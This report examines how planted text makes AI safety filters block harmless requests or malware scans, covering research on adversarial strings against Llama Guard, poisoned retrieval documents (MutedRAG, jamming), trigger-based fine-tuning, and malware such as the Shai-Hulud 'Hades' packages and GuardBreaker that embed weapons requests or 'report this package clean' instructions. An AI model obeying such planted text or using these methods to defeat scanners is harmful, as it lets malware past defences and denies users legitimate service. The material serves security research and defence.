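The Tildes commenter suggested that Anthropic could ignore the string in tool results and respond to it only in prompts. This would have protected an agent that fetches web pages, but not the insurer, whose program puts the claimant's document into the prompt. A reader of Aphyr's blog expected Anthropic to accept the test signal only in a part of the request separate from the input text. This would have protected the insurer as well, because outsiders' text could not reach that part.

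### Should site owners use such text?

Site owners already decide who may post on their pages and which programs may collect those pages. The argument for the string is that it also gave them some say over AI tools, with almost no effort. One Hacker News commenter thought that people who use AI on a project that has asked them not to "kinda deserve this". Another pointed out that a maintainer doesn't need to hide the text.

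Opponents in the same thread compared the practice to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music. They said anyone with a copy of open-source code should be free to study and change it with whatever tools they like. A project may have good reason to reject AI-written contributions, but the string stops Claude whether the user is preparing a contribution, only trying to understand the code, or developing a separate copy.

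The people it stopped also got a misleading explanation. Visitors to Aphyr's blog learned that a safety filter had flagged their chat, but not that the owner objected to AI, so they might have thought that they or the page had done something wrong. A written notice could have explained the objection, though it would have relied on visitors to cooperate.

The Wikipedia editors had a stronger case than most for using the string, because the agent, TomWikiAssist, was breaking a rule and running without close supervision. It says its operator set only a general direction and did not review edits before they appeared. But the editors could also block its account, which stops edits without affecting anything else. If the agent's description is accurate, the string also ended sessions that no longer involved Wikipedia.

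Secrecy could not have kept the method effective. One reader complained that Aphyr had ruined it by publishing it, and predicted that someone would release a tool to strip out the string. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted the string kept secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation. Clawdbot's January change was already a limited tool for stripping it out.

Now that the string no longer works, a site owner who wants the same effect would need text that triggers a real safety filter. One Hacker News commenter suggested adding remarks about how the project's code might be used maliciously. This is harder to defend than using a meaningless test string, because human readers would see alarming text, and a visitor whose assistant reads it may set off a real safety check without knowing why.

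## Experiments that caused harmless requests to be blocked

Since 2024, researchers have measured how hard it is to produce text that triggers a real filter. Some added a short string to harmless prompts and counted how many a filter then blocked. Others planted openly forbidden requests in a collection of documents and counted how often a model refused to answer ordinary questions. Success rates passed 90% under the conditions most favorable to the attacker, but usually fell steeply when the attacker knew less about the target. Most of the models tested are now old.

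### A short string added to harmless prompts

Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao of the University of Michigan published *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* in 2024 and revised it in April 2025. They mainly targeted Llama Guard, a series of filters that Meta lets anyone download. Each version is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe and to name the kind of harm.

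The attacker in this study cannot touch the server where the filter runs, but can change the application's prompt template. They might exploit a bug that lets them overwrite a file on the user's computer, or publish a useful-looking template with the string already in it. Let f be 1 when the filter blocks a text and 0 when it passes it. If m is the user's prompt, t the original template and t′ the altered one, the attacker wants

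f(m + t) = 0 and f(m + t′) = 1

for every harmless m. The success rate is the share of harmless test prompts that trigger a warning once the string is in place.

The attacker doesn't know what users will type, so the string has to work on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers searched for strings using 12 to 20 harmless prompts at a time, then tested them on separate prompts, including everyday questions, programming tasks, and maths and logic problems. Their program started from text that the filter already flagged and altered it step by step, favouring versions that were short and no longer resembled the original. They ran each experiment 20 times and averaged the results.

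The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts blocked for each position of the string. An attacker with full access has the target's internal parameters, while one with query access can only send text and see the response.

| Target | Attacker's access | String at the end | At the start | At a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | Full | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
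| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 (an open chat model) | Full | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Against Llama Guard 3, strings made only of English words averaged only 30 characters and blocked 97.4% of prompts when placed at the end. Strings that also avoided a list of toxic words averaged 49 characters and blocked 97.6% of prompts when placed at the end, but 81.8% when placed at random positions.

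Zhang, Xiong and Mao describe these strings as seemingly safe, which is only partly true. Someone who read the template closely would find a nonsensical fragment, and without the ban on toxic words, it might include alarming words. But few people reread a template that has worked for months, and a fragment this short is easy to miss.

It was easier to make later versions of Llama Guard block harmless requests. The difference was small when the added string came at the end of the request, but when it was placed at random positions, the success rate rose from 53.5% on the first version to 83.5% on the third. The researchers conclude that developers had paid too little attention to false positives. Perhaps training a filter to catch more harmful text also makes it react to weaker signs of harm.

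### Why access, position and length matter

An attacker with full access to the filter can calculate how small changes to the string would shift the filter's verdict and pick the ones that help. An attacker who can only send queries sees the responses and has to guess what to try next. On Llama Guard 3, having only query access lowered the attack's success rate by about 14 percentage points when the string was at the end of the prompt and 32 points when it was at a random position.

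An attacker can also develop a string on one filter and use it against another. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2, a model from the same family, to block 65.8% of prompts. They caused Vicuna to block 54.8% and GPT-4o to block 0.7%.

Full access is a realistic assumption for an application that uses Llama Guard, because the attacker can download the same filter and search without sending the application any requests. The large providers keep the parameters of their filters secret, so the lower rows of the table and the transfer results are a better guide to what an attacker could do against those filters.

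Even the 85.1% for Llama Guard 3 with queries only may overstate what an attacker without inside access could achieve. The search program took replacement words from a list that the researchers had compiled from words common in their full-access attacks, which are possible only on open models. The queries-only attack therefore relied on some inside knowledge, which probably helped more against Llama Guard 3 than against GPT-4o.

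Position matters partly because a string made for one fixed place only has to work there, while one inserted at random might have to work in the middle of a logic puzzle. The end of the prompt is also closest to where Llama Guard starts generating its verdict, which may be why strings at the end affected the first version so much more than strings at the start.

The figures for random positions are a closer match for a garage that sends an invoice to an insurer. The garage controls only its own document, and the insurer's program may add instructions or other customers' documents after it, so the garage can't be sure where the string will go, as someone who tampers with a template can.

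The attack also succeeded less often as prompts got longer. The everyday questions were mostly under 300 characters, while logic and programming tasks often exceeded 1,000. The longest prompts had about 3,000 characters, less than two printed pages. A medical report can be many times longer, so these experiments can't reliably predict how often the attack would work if the string were inserted in one.

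Harmless text probably dilutes the effect of a suspicious passage. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar without an attacker. It gave five filters 1,569 safe questions from collections designed to expose excessive caution, first alone and then with harmless Wikipedia passages. The added passages changed the verdict about 14% of the time, and around two thirds of those changes corrected a mistaken "unsafe" to "safe".

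The other third were new false positives, or roughly one question in twenty, even though every document was harmless. The same dilution also reduces safety, because most of the verdicts that changed on harmful questions had previously been correct.

### Does reasoning explain GPT-4o's resistance?

Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because reasoning models work through a request step by step, which makes meaningless text less likely to disrupt them. They also mention a similarly low success rate on Google's Gemini, but give no figure.

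GPT-4o starts writing its answer immediately, unlike reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which came out later in 2024 and was trained to work through a problem first. The proposed explanation therefore doesn't fit GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's low figure has other possible explanations. The Llama Guard results count verdicts from a filter, while the GPT-4o results count refusals by the model itself. Llama Guard has to choose between two labels, but a chat model that receives a maths problem followed by a stray fragment can ignore the fragment and solve the problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 is also a chat model and refused far more often. GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-3.5 and had different safety training, and the experiment doesn't separate those two effects.

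GPT-4o was also less affected when the researchers tampered with the model instead of the prompt. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models by training them further on the customers' own examples. After fine-tuning on ten examples of an assistant declining harmless requests, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless prompts and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. The researchers then used twenty examples to teach the models to decline only when the prompt contained an ordinary-looking trigger sentence. With the trigger present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of prompts and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. This attack requires access to the training data, so it is mainly a risk for companies that fine-tune their own versions.

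A better test of the explanation is to attack a filter that does reason. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* by slightly altering harmless photographs so that filters for images and text would flag them, whatever a user asked about the picture. One of their four targets, ShieldVLM, reasons about how the image and text relate before it decides. It wrongly flagged the altered photographs in 70% to 77% of tests with realistic user requests. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which labels content without reasoning this way, wrongly flagged them in 78% to 84%.

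Reasoning may account for the gap of a few points, but the two filters differ in other ways too. Reasoning did not prevent the attack. These attackers had full access, so the result does not show whether reasoning would help more against someone who can only send queries.

More reasoning made little difference in the experiments by She and colleagues either. They used gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a filter and gave it harmful questions with harmless documents added. Raising its reasoning effort reduced the share of verdicts that changed by only about 0.5 percentage points when it judged questions, and by 1.5 when it judged answers. Reasoning can also create a weakness, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger reasoning filters could be made to reason for longer.

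### Forbidden requests in a document collection

An attacker can get harmless requests blocked without confusing a filter, by planting a request that almost any model should decline. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this attack, which they call MutedRAG, on retrieval-augmented generation. Each planted text contains a plainly forbidden request and wording that draws the model's attention away from the user's question.

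The attack has to meet two conditions. First, the retriever, the component that ranks documents by their similarity to the question, must include the planted text among those it passes on. In the main experiments it passed on five. Second, the model must respond to the planted text by refusing, even though the other documents may contain the answer. The overall success rate is the product of the two:

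success = share of questions that retrieve a planted text × share of those that the model then refuses.

The researchers used three public collections of questions and documents and tested eight models. The table gives the results for an attacker who doesn't know which retriever the application uses and plants one text for each question.

| Collection | Documents | Questions attacked | Planted texts as a share of the collection | Success on GPT-4 | Range across eight models |
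|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4,232 | 0.081% | 79% | 65–97% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 2,995 | 0.112% | 25% | 25–69% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,070 | 0.069% | 25% | 25–65% |

Retrieval explains little of the difference between GPT-4's results on the three datasets. The retriever returned a planted text for every attacked question on HotpotQA, and the figures imply that it did so for about 95% on Natural Questions and 81% on MS-MARCO. When a planted text was in the context, GPT-4 refused 79% of the time on HotpotQA, but only 27% on Natural Questions and 30% on MS-MARCO.

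The type of question may be responsible. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from several documents, and the application failed to answer 43% of them before the attack, compared with 13% in the other collections. Suo and colleagues removed the unanswered questions from the test, but many of the remaining ones may still have been hard. A model with weak evidence for an answer could be easier to distract.

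The planted texts did more than take up space, however. For comparison, the researchers adapted an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, with texts suggesting that the answer isn't available. With GPT-4, this attack prevented an answer to only 1.6% of HotpotQA questions. The comparison doesn't show how much of MutedRAG's advantage came from the forbidden request and how much from the wording that redirected the model to it.

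The number of planted texts per question is a better measure of an attacker's effort than their share of the collection, which depends mostly on the collection's size. Planted texts made up only 0.081% of the HotpotQA collection, but that was 4,232 texts. Suppressing a single answer takes only one text, which would make up 0.05% of an insurer's collection of 2,000 documents.

Suo and colleagues needed fewer texts when they knew the retriever, because they could write each text to match several similar questions. On HotpotQA, 785 texts, or 0.015% of the collection, covered all 4,232 questions, and success on GPT-4 was again 79%. On MS-MARCO, many questions no longer retrieved a planted text, and success on GPT-4 fell to 19%.

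These rates measure refusals by the model, not blocks by a separate filter, so a program that checks only for blocks will miss the refusals. The researchers also counted replies such as "Sorry, I don't know" as successes, but their instructions told the model to say so when it didn't know, so some of the successes may have had little to do with safety.

The rate for a filter could be higher or lower. A filter that processes the whole context might react to a forbidden request even without attention-grabbing wording, because its task isn't to answer the user's question. A filter that checks only what the user typed will never receive the planted text. The harmless documents around the request could also make a filter more likely to classify the input as safe, as they did in the tests by She and colleagues.

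### Jamming an answer with one document

Someone might want to suppress a particular answer. For example, a garage with a history of complaints would benefit if the insurer's assistant could not answer questions about it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024). They planted one document per question and counted how often an application stopped answering questions it had previously answered.

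Unlike a false answer, a refusal gives users nothing to check against the facts. Models often refuse on the grounds that they lack information or that an answer might be unsafe, so one more refusal is unlikely to attract attention. The researchers tried to cause refusals on both of these grounds, and also on the grounds that an answer might be misleading.

In their main method, the attacker repeatedly edits their own document, asks the application the question and keeps the changes that bring the reply closer to a refusal. This doesn't require a forbidden request, an instruction to the model or knowledge of which model or retriever the application uses. It does require many queries. The search took an average of 160 rounds with 32 changes tried in each, or about 5,000 queries for one document. An operator who monitors for unusual traffic would have a good chance of noticing.

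On six small and medium-sized open models, this method jammed between 28% and 73% of questions. The documents rarely worked on other models. Their success rate ranged from 0% to 13% on larger or proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5.

Shafran and colleagues also made documents specifically for three proprietary models. These documents jammed 30% of questions on GPT-4o mini, 10% on GPT-4o and 30% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. But each test used only ten questions, so the GPT-4o result is one jammed question. The researchers rightly call this part of their work inconclusive.

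MutedRAG's plain requests were more robust than these optimised documents. Jamming succeeded on only 2% to 16% of reworded user questions, while MutedRAG still succeeded on 97% of reworded HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5. When the number of retrieved documents rose from five to ten, jamming's success rate fell from 66% to 51% on Llama 2 and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna, while MutedRAG became more successful.

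This difference may arise because an optimised document exploits quirks in how one model reacts to an odd sequence of words, so a small change in the surrounding text can undo the effect. Any model with safety training, however, should recognise the meaning of a forbidden request. The same reasoning would explain why the strings made for Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect on GPT-4o. It would also make plain requests more practical for someone who knows little about the target.

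Both attacks are limited in practice because the attacker has to anticipate the question. This is easiest when an application uses the same questions every time, as an insurer might with a standard checklist for claims. Both kinds of planted text also score as unusual in software that measures how natural a passage is, although a more careful attacker might be able to fix that.

In the jamming study, Llama 2 7B was the easiest of the compared models to jam, even though it ranked highest on DecodingTrust, a standard benchmark of trustworthiness. Shafran and colleagues argue that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers is easier to push into refusing. This link is plausible but not established, because the study compared only three small models and Llama 2 7B sometimes ranked lower for safety on one other benchmark.

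One of their observations involved a separate filter and no attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answer when asked where *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit content. A document that named the programme might also have triggered the filter.

### What the results mean for current models

MutedRAG tested June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o date from 2024. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Michigan experiments or MutedRAG on current models, and providers have since changed both their models and filters. The exact percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for a system built today.

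More recent work often uses old models too. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of jamming for comparison, but only on Llama 2 and Mistral. The jamming produced outright refusals in 5% to 51% of cases. The paper's own attack aimed for fluent but noncommittal answers, which would be harder for an application to detect than a block or a refusal.

There is better evidence that planted documents still influence newer models. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used them to steer GPT-5.4-mini to answers the attacker chose 62% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 55% of the time. These were wrong answers rather than refusals, but the experiment shows that an outsider's text can still get through retrieval and change what the model does, and MutedRAG depends on both.

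Among studies of separate filters, the closest recent counterpart to the Michigan study is Shi and colleagues' work on altered photographs. With full access to every filter they targeted, they succeeded in roughly three quarters or more of realistic tests on most of them. Photographs made for one filter worked on another less than 4% of the time. The Michigan strings carried over much better to other open models, though not to GPT-4o.

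In that study the filters flagged at most 0.4% of the original photographs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that this low rate resulted from the design, because the researchers had already removed pictures and user requests that caused false positives. The same paper reports that one filter blocked 76% to 81% of harmless text that was chosen to be hard to judge but had not been altered to fool the filter.

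The risk for an application therefore depends on which filter it uses. If the filter is openly available, an attacker can study an identical copy and could craft a short string that makes it block most short requests. Such a string is much less likely to work against a provider's private filter, but the attacker could still plant text that the filter is meant to block, or harmless text on a subject that it often blocks by mistake. For example, a page from a biology textbook might have triggered Claude Fable 5's filter while it was still blocking almost all biology queries.

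## Malicious files that make AI security scanners stop

When a filter blocks one of the insurer's documents, a clerk can write the missing summary by hand. A block does more damage when the model's answer is itself the safety check. Suppose a program asks a model whether a file is dangerous, but text in the file triggers the filter, so the program gets no verdict. If the program then lets the file through because no danger was reported, the file's author has bypassed the check without convincing the model that the file is safe.

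In June 2026, security companies found that a wave of infected software packages contained text that seemed meant to make AI security scanners stop. By the end of August, researchers had found the same idea in an attack by a Russia-aligned group on a target in Ukraine.

### How silence becomes a pass

Most programs include packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Almost anyone can publish a package, and someone who steals a maintainer's credentials can publish under the maintainer's name. Scanners that look for known patterns can miss malicious code that its author has obfuscated (scrambled to hide what it does). A language model can often tell that a scrambled file is suspicious even if it can't unscramble it. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, writes that many teams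 now have a model check a suspicious package before they trust it.

An AI security scanner typically tells the model to act as a malware analyst, pastes in the file and asks whether it is dangerous. Suppose the scanner asks for a list of problems and holds back any package with at least one. For a harmless file, the model returns an empty list and the package passes. If a filter blocks the request, the reply contains no list, and code that treats a missing list as an empty one also passes the package. The scanner's records then look the same whether the model cleared the file or never assessed it.

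A scanner that required the word "clean" before releasing a package would hold back the blocked file. The weakness is therefore in the code around the model, which fails open. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) warns that any pipeline that treats a refusal to analyse a file as "clean" has this weakness.

Adding flagged text takes an attacker almost no effort. Programming languages let programmers write comments, which the computer skips when it runs the program, so a comment doesn't change what the malware does. But the model receives the comments along with the code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) brought the technique to a wider audience, and a reader replied that attackers don't need comments. They could put the text in variable names, which the model also receives and which usually don't affect how a program runs.

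### Weapons text in the Hades packages

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It steals passwords and access tokens from developers' machines and uses them to publish infected versions of the developers' own packages, so one missed package can lead to many more infected ones. Zscaler dates the first wave to September 2025 and attributes the early waves to a group called TeamPCP. On 12 May 2026, the group released the worm's complete source code, so other people may have run the later waves.

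The early June wave is named after "Hades - The End for the Damned", the description the worm gave the online repositories where it stored stolen data. SC Media reported that Socket, a company that monitors software packages, announced 37 infected files in 19 PyPI packages on 7 June and another 23 package versions the next day. Some of the packages were established tools for genetics research, and others were new packages with names that resembled popular ones.

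In *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, written for the security company Endor Labs, Raj (2026) analyses six of the research packages. One was version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, a package for machine learning on graphs. It included a JavaScript file, `_index.js`, of about 5.4 million bytes. The first 99 lines were a comment, and all the malicious code was on line 101. In the comment, the attacker imitated a classified briefing, declared the model's safety rules suspended and requested instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons.

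OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages and software flaws, reports the same kind of text in gpsea. JFrog (2026) found a jailbreak prompt, meaning text meant to override a model's safety rules, only in a second variant of the Hades malware. It names four packages with that variant, none of them ensmallen or gpsea, so these sources together identify six packages.

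The researchers at first disagreed about the text's purpose. JFrog initially thought it targeted AI coding assistants, which often load a project's files automatically and might then stop following their safety rules. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a trick against scanners that feed the beginning of a file to a model. The trick could make the model refuse, confuse it, or lead it to classify the file before reaching the malware. By 15 June, Cohen had also concluded that the attacker wanted to prevent scanners from reaching a verdict.

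The attackers left no explanation, but the text makes more sense as a way to stop scanners than as an instruction to coding assistants. A coding assistant that followed it would have written about weapons, which would not help someone steal passwords.

Cohen also considers why the text is at the top of the file. A filter that checks the whole request at once would react to the text wherever it appeared. But an agent may read a long file in pieces, and text at the top can cause a block before the agent has read any of the real code.

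### Two descriptions of one release

StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects automated build systems, describes the start of `_index.js` differently from Raj. StepSecurity says the attacker instructs any model reading the file to ignore the code that follows, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a report saying it is safe. A scanner that followed these instructions would return a false verdict, whereas the text Raj describes would more likely lead to no verdict. Zscaler gives the same description but credits it to StepSecurity, so it doesn't count as a second observation.

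Raj and StepSecurity both name ensmallen 0.8.101, so the discrepancy probably isn't due to their examining different packages. Their accounts of that release also conflict in other ways. Raj reports that the attackers left the package's Python start-up file unchanged and hid the trigger in a compiled component, while StepSecurity reports a trigger in the start-up file. They also give different version numbers for Bun, the program that the malware downloads to run its JavaScript.

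These differences suggest that the two companies examined different files. A single PyPI release can contain several files, each for a different kind of computer. StepSecurity also treats 29 packages as carrying an identical payload, so it may have taken some details from one of the others. Zscaler lists two digital fingerprints for `_index.js` and labels one of them a variant, so at least two versions of the file were in circulation. But Zscaler doesn't match either fingerprint to a package or to an opening text.

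One comment may also have contained both messages, since Raj prints only a few of its 99 lines. No published analysis establishes whether the two descriptions concern different samples. The weapons text is better supported, because Endor Labs, Socket and OSV all describe it, while only StepSecurity describes the order to report the package clean.

### One file, several models

Cohen tested how models handled one infected file that opened with weapons-related text. Cohen gave the file to chatbots, models called directly through an API, Claude Code, and a model running locally through Ollama, a program for running open models. Cohen's description of the malware matches an npm package, so the file may not be one of those that Endor Labs found on PyPI.

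| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every way of calling it that Cohen tried | Blocked |
| Gemini through its API | Blocked |
| Gemini in its chatbot | Finished and caught the malware |
| ChatGPT | Finished and reported the planted text and the obfuscated code |
| DeepSeek | Finished and reported both |
| Qwen, run locally | Finished and reported both |

The blocked models were not necessarily worse at finding malware. Cohen watched some of the blocked replies as they formed. The model had begun to point out the suspicious code, the obfuscation and even the planted text when a filter replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. A scanner that receives replies as a stream could therefore have part of a correct warning before the block, but it will throw that warning away if its developer follows Anthropic's general advice to discard incomplete replies.

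A test in a chatbot doesn't always predict how the API will respond. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but its API blocked the file. A developer who tested only the chatbot might have built a scanner on the API expecting the same result. The block may have come from the protections that Google's customers can't switch off, but Cohen doesn't identify which filter acted.

Cohen concludes that the results depended almost entirely on whether a filter screened the request before the model analyzed the file. This is a good explanation for Gemini and for the local Qwen model, which ran without a provider's filter. It is less convincing for ChatGPT, because OpenAI filters requests too. More likely, OpenAI's filter checked this file and let it through. If so, a provider can filter requests and still allow this kind of analysis, at least for some files.

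A less formal test gave the same result for Claude. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reported on 12 June that an X user had asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the Hades file and received the message "Chat paused". Tom's Hardware called the test unscientific and expected companies to configure dedicated malware scanners more carefully. It was more concerned about developers who casually ask a chatbot whether a newly installed package is safe.

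The JFrog test used only one file, so it can't show how often such text works. Its results also reflect the filter settings of June 2026, and Cohen warned that results would change as providers adjusted their filters. Anthropic has since loosened its filters to let more harmless work through, but they are still supposed to catch a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The same file might still block a scan today, but only a new test could show whether it does.

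### GuardBreaker in Ukraine

The Slovak security company ESET found a simpler version of the technique in a script that the group UAC-0099 used early in an attack on a Ukrainian target. The group had added a comment to the script with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings more malware onto the computer.

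UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. It breaks into networks and has passed confirmed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described the infection chain in a July advisory.

The comment's simplicity may help an attacker who doesn't know what scanner a target uses, because the comment doesn't have to be tailored to one model. Neither do the plainly forbidden requests that Suo and colleagues planted among documents.

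ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 expected AI to be part of the target's defences. The group's malware had also checked for software that analysts use to take programs apart and inspect network traffic, which shows that the group anticipates being studied. But adding a comment takes so little effort that the group may have included it just in case the target used AI. ESET doesn't give a case in which the comment stopped a scanner.

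ESET classifies GuardBreaker as a simple form of prompt injection, in which text from an outsider changes what a model does. Prompt injection usually works only if the model follows the outsider's instructions, but a filter can block the text just by recognising its subject. StepSecurity and Zscaler both stress keeping a package's text separate from the scanner's instructions. This makes it harder for an attacker to instruct the model, but a filter that checks the whole context will still examine the package's text and may block it.

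### Earlier attempts to get a clean verdict

Before these cases, malware authors mostly tried to trick the model into giving the wrong answer. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that its author called Skynet. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it to the malware database VirusTotal in early June 2025. It contained text telling the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. When the researchers tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both continued the analysis. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

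Other malware authors made similar claims. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a script called FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The script opened with a two-line comment describing it as merely a prime number generator, but it contained no code for generating primes. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

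The Talos team collected 84 samples, dating from January 2025 to July 2026, from four malware families that used text to influence AI analysis. In its tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That rate would be poor for an attacker targeting one well-defended company, but could be acceptable to one who publishes dozens of packages.

Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, studied false safety claims on a larger scale. In March 2026 it found programs containing thousands of lines of repetitive notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was safe. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare's researchers added such notices to 100 programs they knew to be malicious or abusive and made 18,400 calls to seven models.

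When the programs contained no notices, the models detected 67.3% of them on average. When notices made up less than 1% of a file, detection fell to 53.3%. When they made up more than 25%, it rose to 99%, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud. One cheaper model was especially easy to mislead, and its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 notices or fewer.

Some of the notices accidentally prevented a verdict. When a file contained 1,000 or more of them, two of the stronger models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of an answer in the required format. Cloudflare recognised that this could paralyse an automated defence, just as a false verdict could deceive it. However, it excluded malformed replies from its detection rates by share of comments, so those rates don't show how often a scanner would have received no usable answer.

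At least one malware author seems to have tried to cause errors. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* that Gaslight, a malicious program for Apple computers, tries to make AI-assisted analysis show errors.

| Case | What the text was for | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet (Check Point Research) | A false clean verdict | None on o3 or GPT-4.1 |
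| Safety notices (Cloudflare) | A false clean verdict | Detection fell from 67% to 53% with few notices and rose to 99% with many |
| Shai-Hulud sample (Cohen) | No verdict | Blocked Claude and Gemini's API; the other set-ups finished |
| GuardBreaker (ESET) | No verdict | No figures |

To get a false clean verdict, an attacker has to deceive the model, so a more capable or more suspicious model offers some protection. For example, it might recognize a false claim about prime numbers by reading the code. But an attacker can cause a block without deceiving the model, by including a request that the filter was built to stop. Putting a better model behind the same filter won't prevent the block.

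In another respect, causing a block is a weaker attack than getting the model to call a malicious file clean. A false clean verdict can get a file past even a scanner that fails closed, because the scanner receives a normal answer. A block works only against a scanner that fails open, letting unassessed files through. If the scanner instead holds those files for another check, the flagged text draws attention to the malware. The success of GuardBreaker or the Hades text therefore depends less on which model a company uses than on how the company's own code handles a block.

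### Detection without a verdict from a model

No public figures show how many scanners such text has stopped, or how many infected packages got through as a result. The JFrog test shows that the text could block several common set-ups, but it does not show how many companies used them to approve packages or what their software did when no answer came back.

The size of the Shai-Hulud campaign doesn't show whether text aimed at AI scanners helped it spread. Socket's report counted 471 infected package versions and files, 411 of them on npm, but Zscaler records no such text in any wave before the PyPI packages of June 2026. By then the worm had already spread widely by stealing credentials and abusing automated publishing systems, and it would probably have kept spreading without the text about weapons.

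Conventional detection still worked on the Hades packages. Socket lists several methods that the comment didn't affect, including searches for known patterns, tests for the randomness typical of scrambled code, and rules about how a program behaves when it runs. Raj reports that PyPI quarantined all six research packages within 30 minutes of publication, after an alert from Endor Labs.

The packages showed many other signs of being malicious. The attackers had uploaded the six with Bun, a JavaScript tool that Python developers don't normally use for publishing. According to Raj, none of the new versions had a matching change in the projects' public code. The npm malware in the JFrog test ran a program during installation, even though the package supposedly held only type definitions, which describe code to other programs and don't need to run anything. Cohen points out that none of these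 signals depends on what a model concludes.

Socket's AI scanner correctly flagged langchain-core-mcp, one of the campaign's packages, and a reader of Schneier's post asked whether this meant the scanner had withstood the weapons text. The detection doesn't answer that question because the package didn't contain the text. The text was at the top of `_index.js`, and Socket explains that the package searched the computer for that file but did not include it.

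The main risk is to companies that rely on a model alone or let it decide which files get further checks. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president of artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security that some other layers of detection may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. The planted text can help those layers. Fetterman notes that text written to influence a model has to be in plain language, so ordinary software can search for it. A request for weapons instructions does not belong in a genetics package, and finding one is a good reason to check the rest of the file.

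## Why a block can outlast the text that caused it

Chat assistants and agents often keep what they have read and send it to the model again with later requests. One passage can therefore keep blocking requests long after it arrived, even if its author does nothing more. A malware scanner, by contrast, usually flags a file once and then continues to the next file.

### A conversation that can't continue

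Because a chat application resends the earlier turns with each new message, the filter checks all of them again every time.

Suppose one of the insurer's clerks is using a chat assistant. In the trace below, m1 to m4 are the clerk's messages, a1 is the model's reply, and d is a garage's invoice that contains a flagged passage.

| Turn | The clerk's message | What the application sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
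| 1 | m1: Which form does a hail claim need? | m1 | Answer a1 |
| 2 | m2: Summarise this invoice (d attached) | m1, a1, m2, d | Blocked |
| 3 | m3: Never mind, draft a letter to the driver | m1, a1, m2, d, m3 | Blocked |
| 4 | m4: Are you there? | m1, a1, m2, d, m3, m4 | Blocked |

The third and fourth messages are harmless, but both requests still contain d. Rewording the messages won't help, and neither will deleting only the latest failed one. If the application had removed m2 and d after the second turn, it would have sent m1, a1 and m3 next, and the clerk would probably have got the letter.

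Anthropic tells developers to reset the context after a block by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered it, or clearing the history. If they carry on without a reset, the blocks continue. Anthropic's sample program clears the whole history, so this clerk loses one answer about a form. An agent that has worked on a problem for three hours would lose much more. The application can't safely ask the model to summarise the old conversation first, because that request would also contain d.

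Claude Code users had this problem in April 2026, when Anthropic was introducing new cybersecurity filters. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions of exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and got the same error each time. Other researchers found that Claude Code rejected even simple follow-up messages if the filter had flagged something earlier in the conversation, so they had to start again. Similar tasks had worked days before. A saved conversation can therefore become unusable when the provider changes its filter, even if nobody has added any text.

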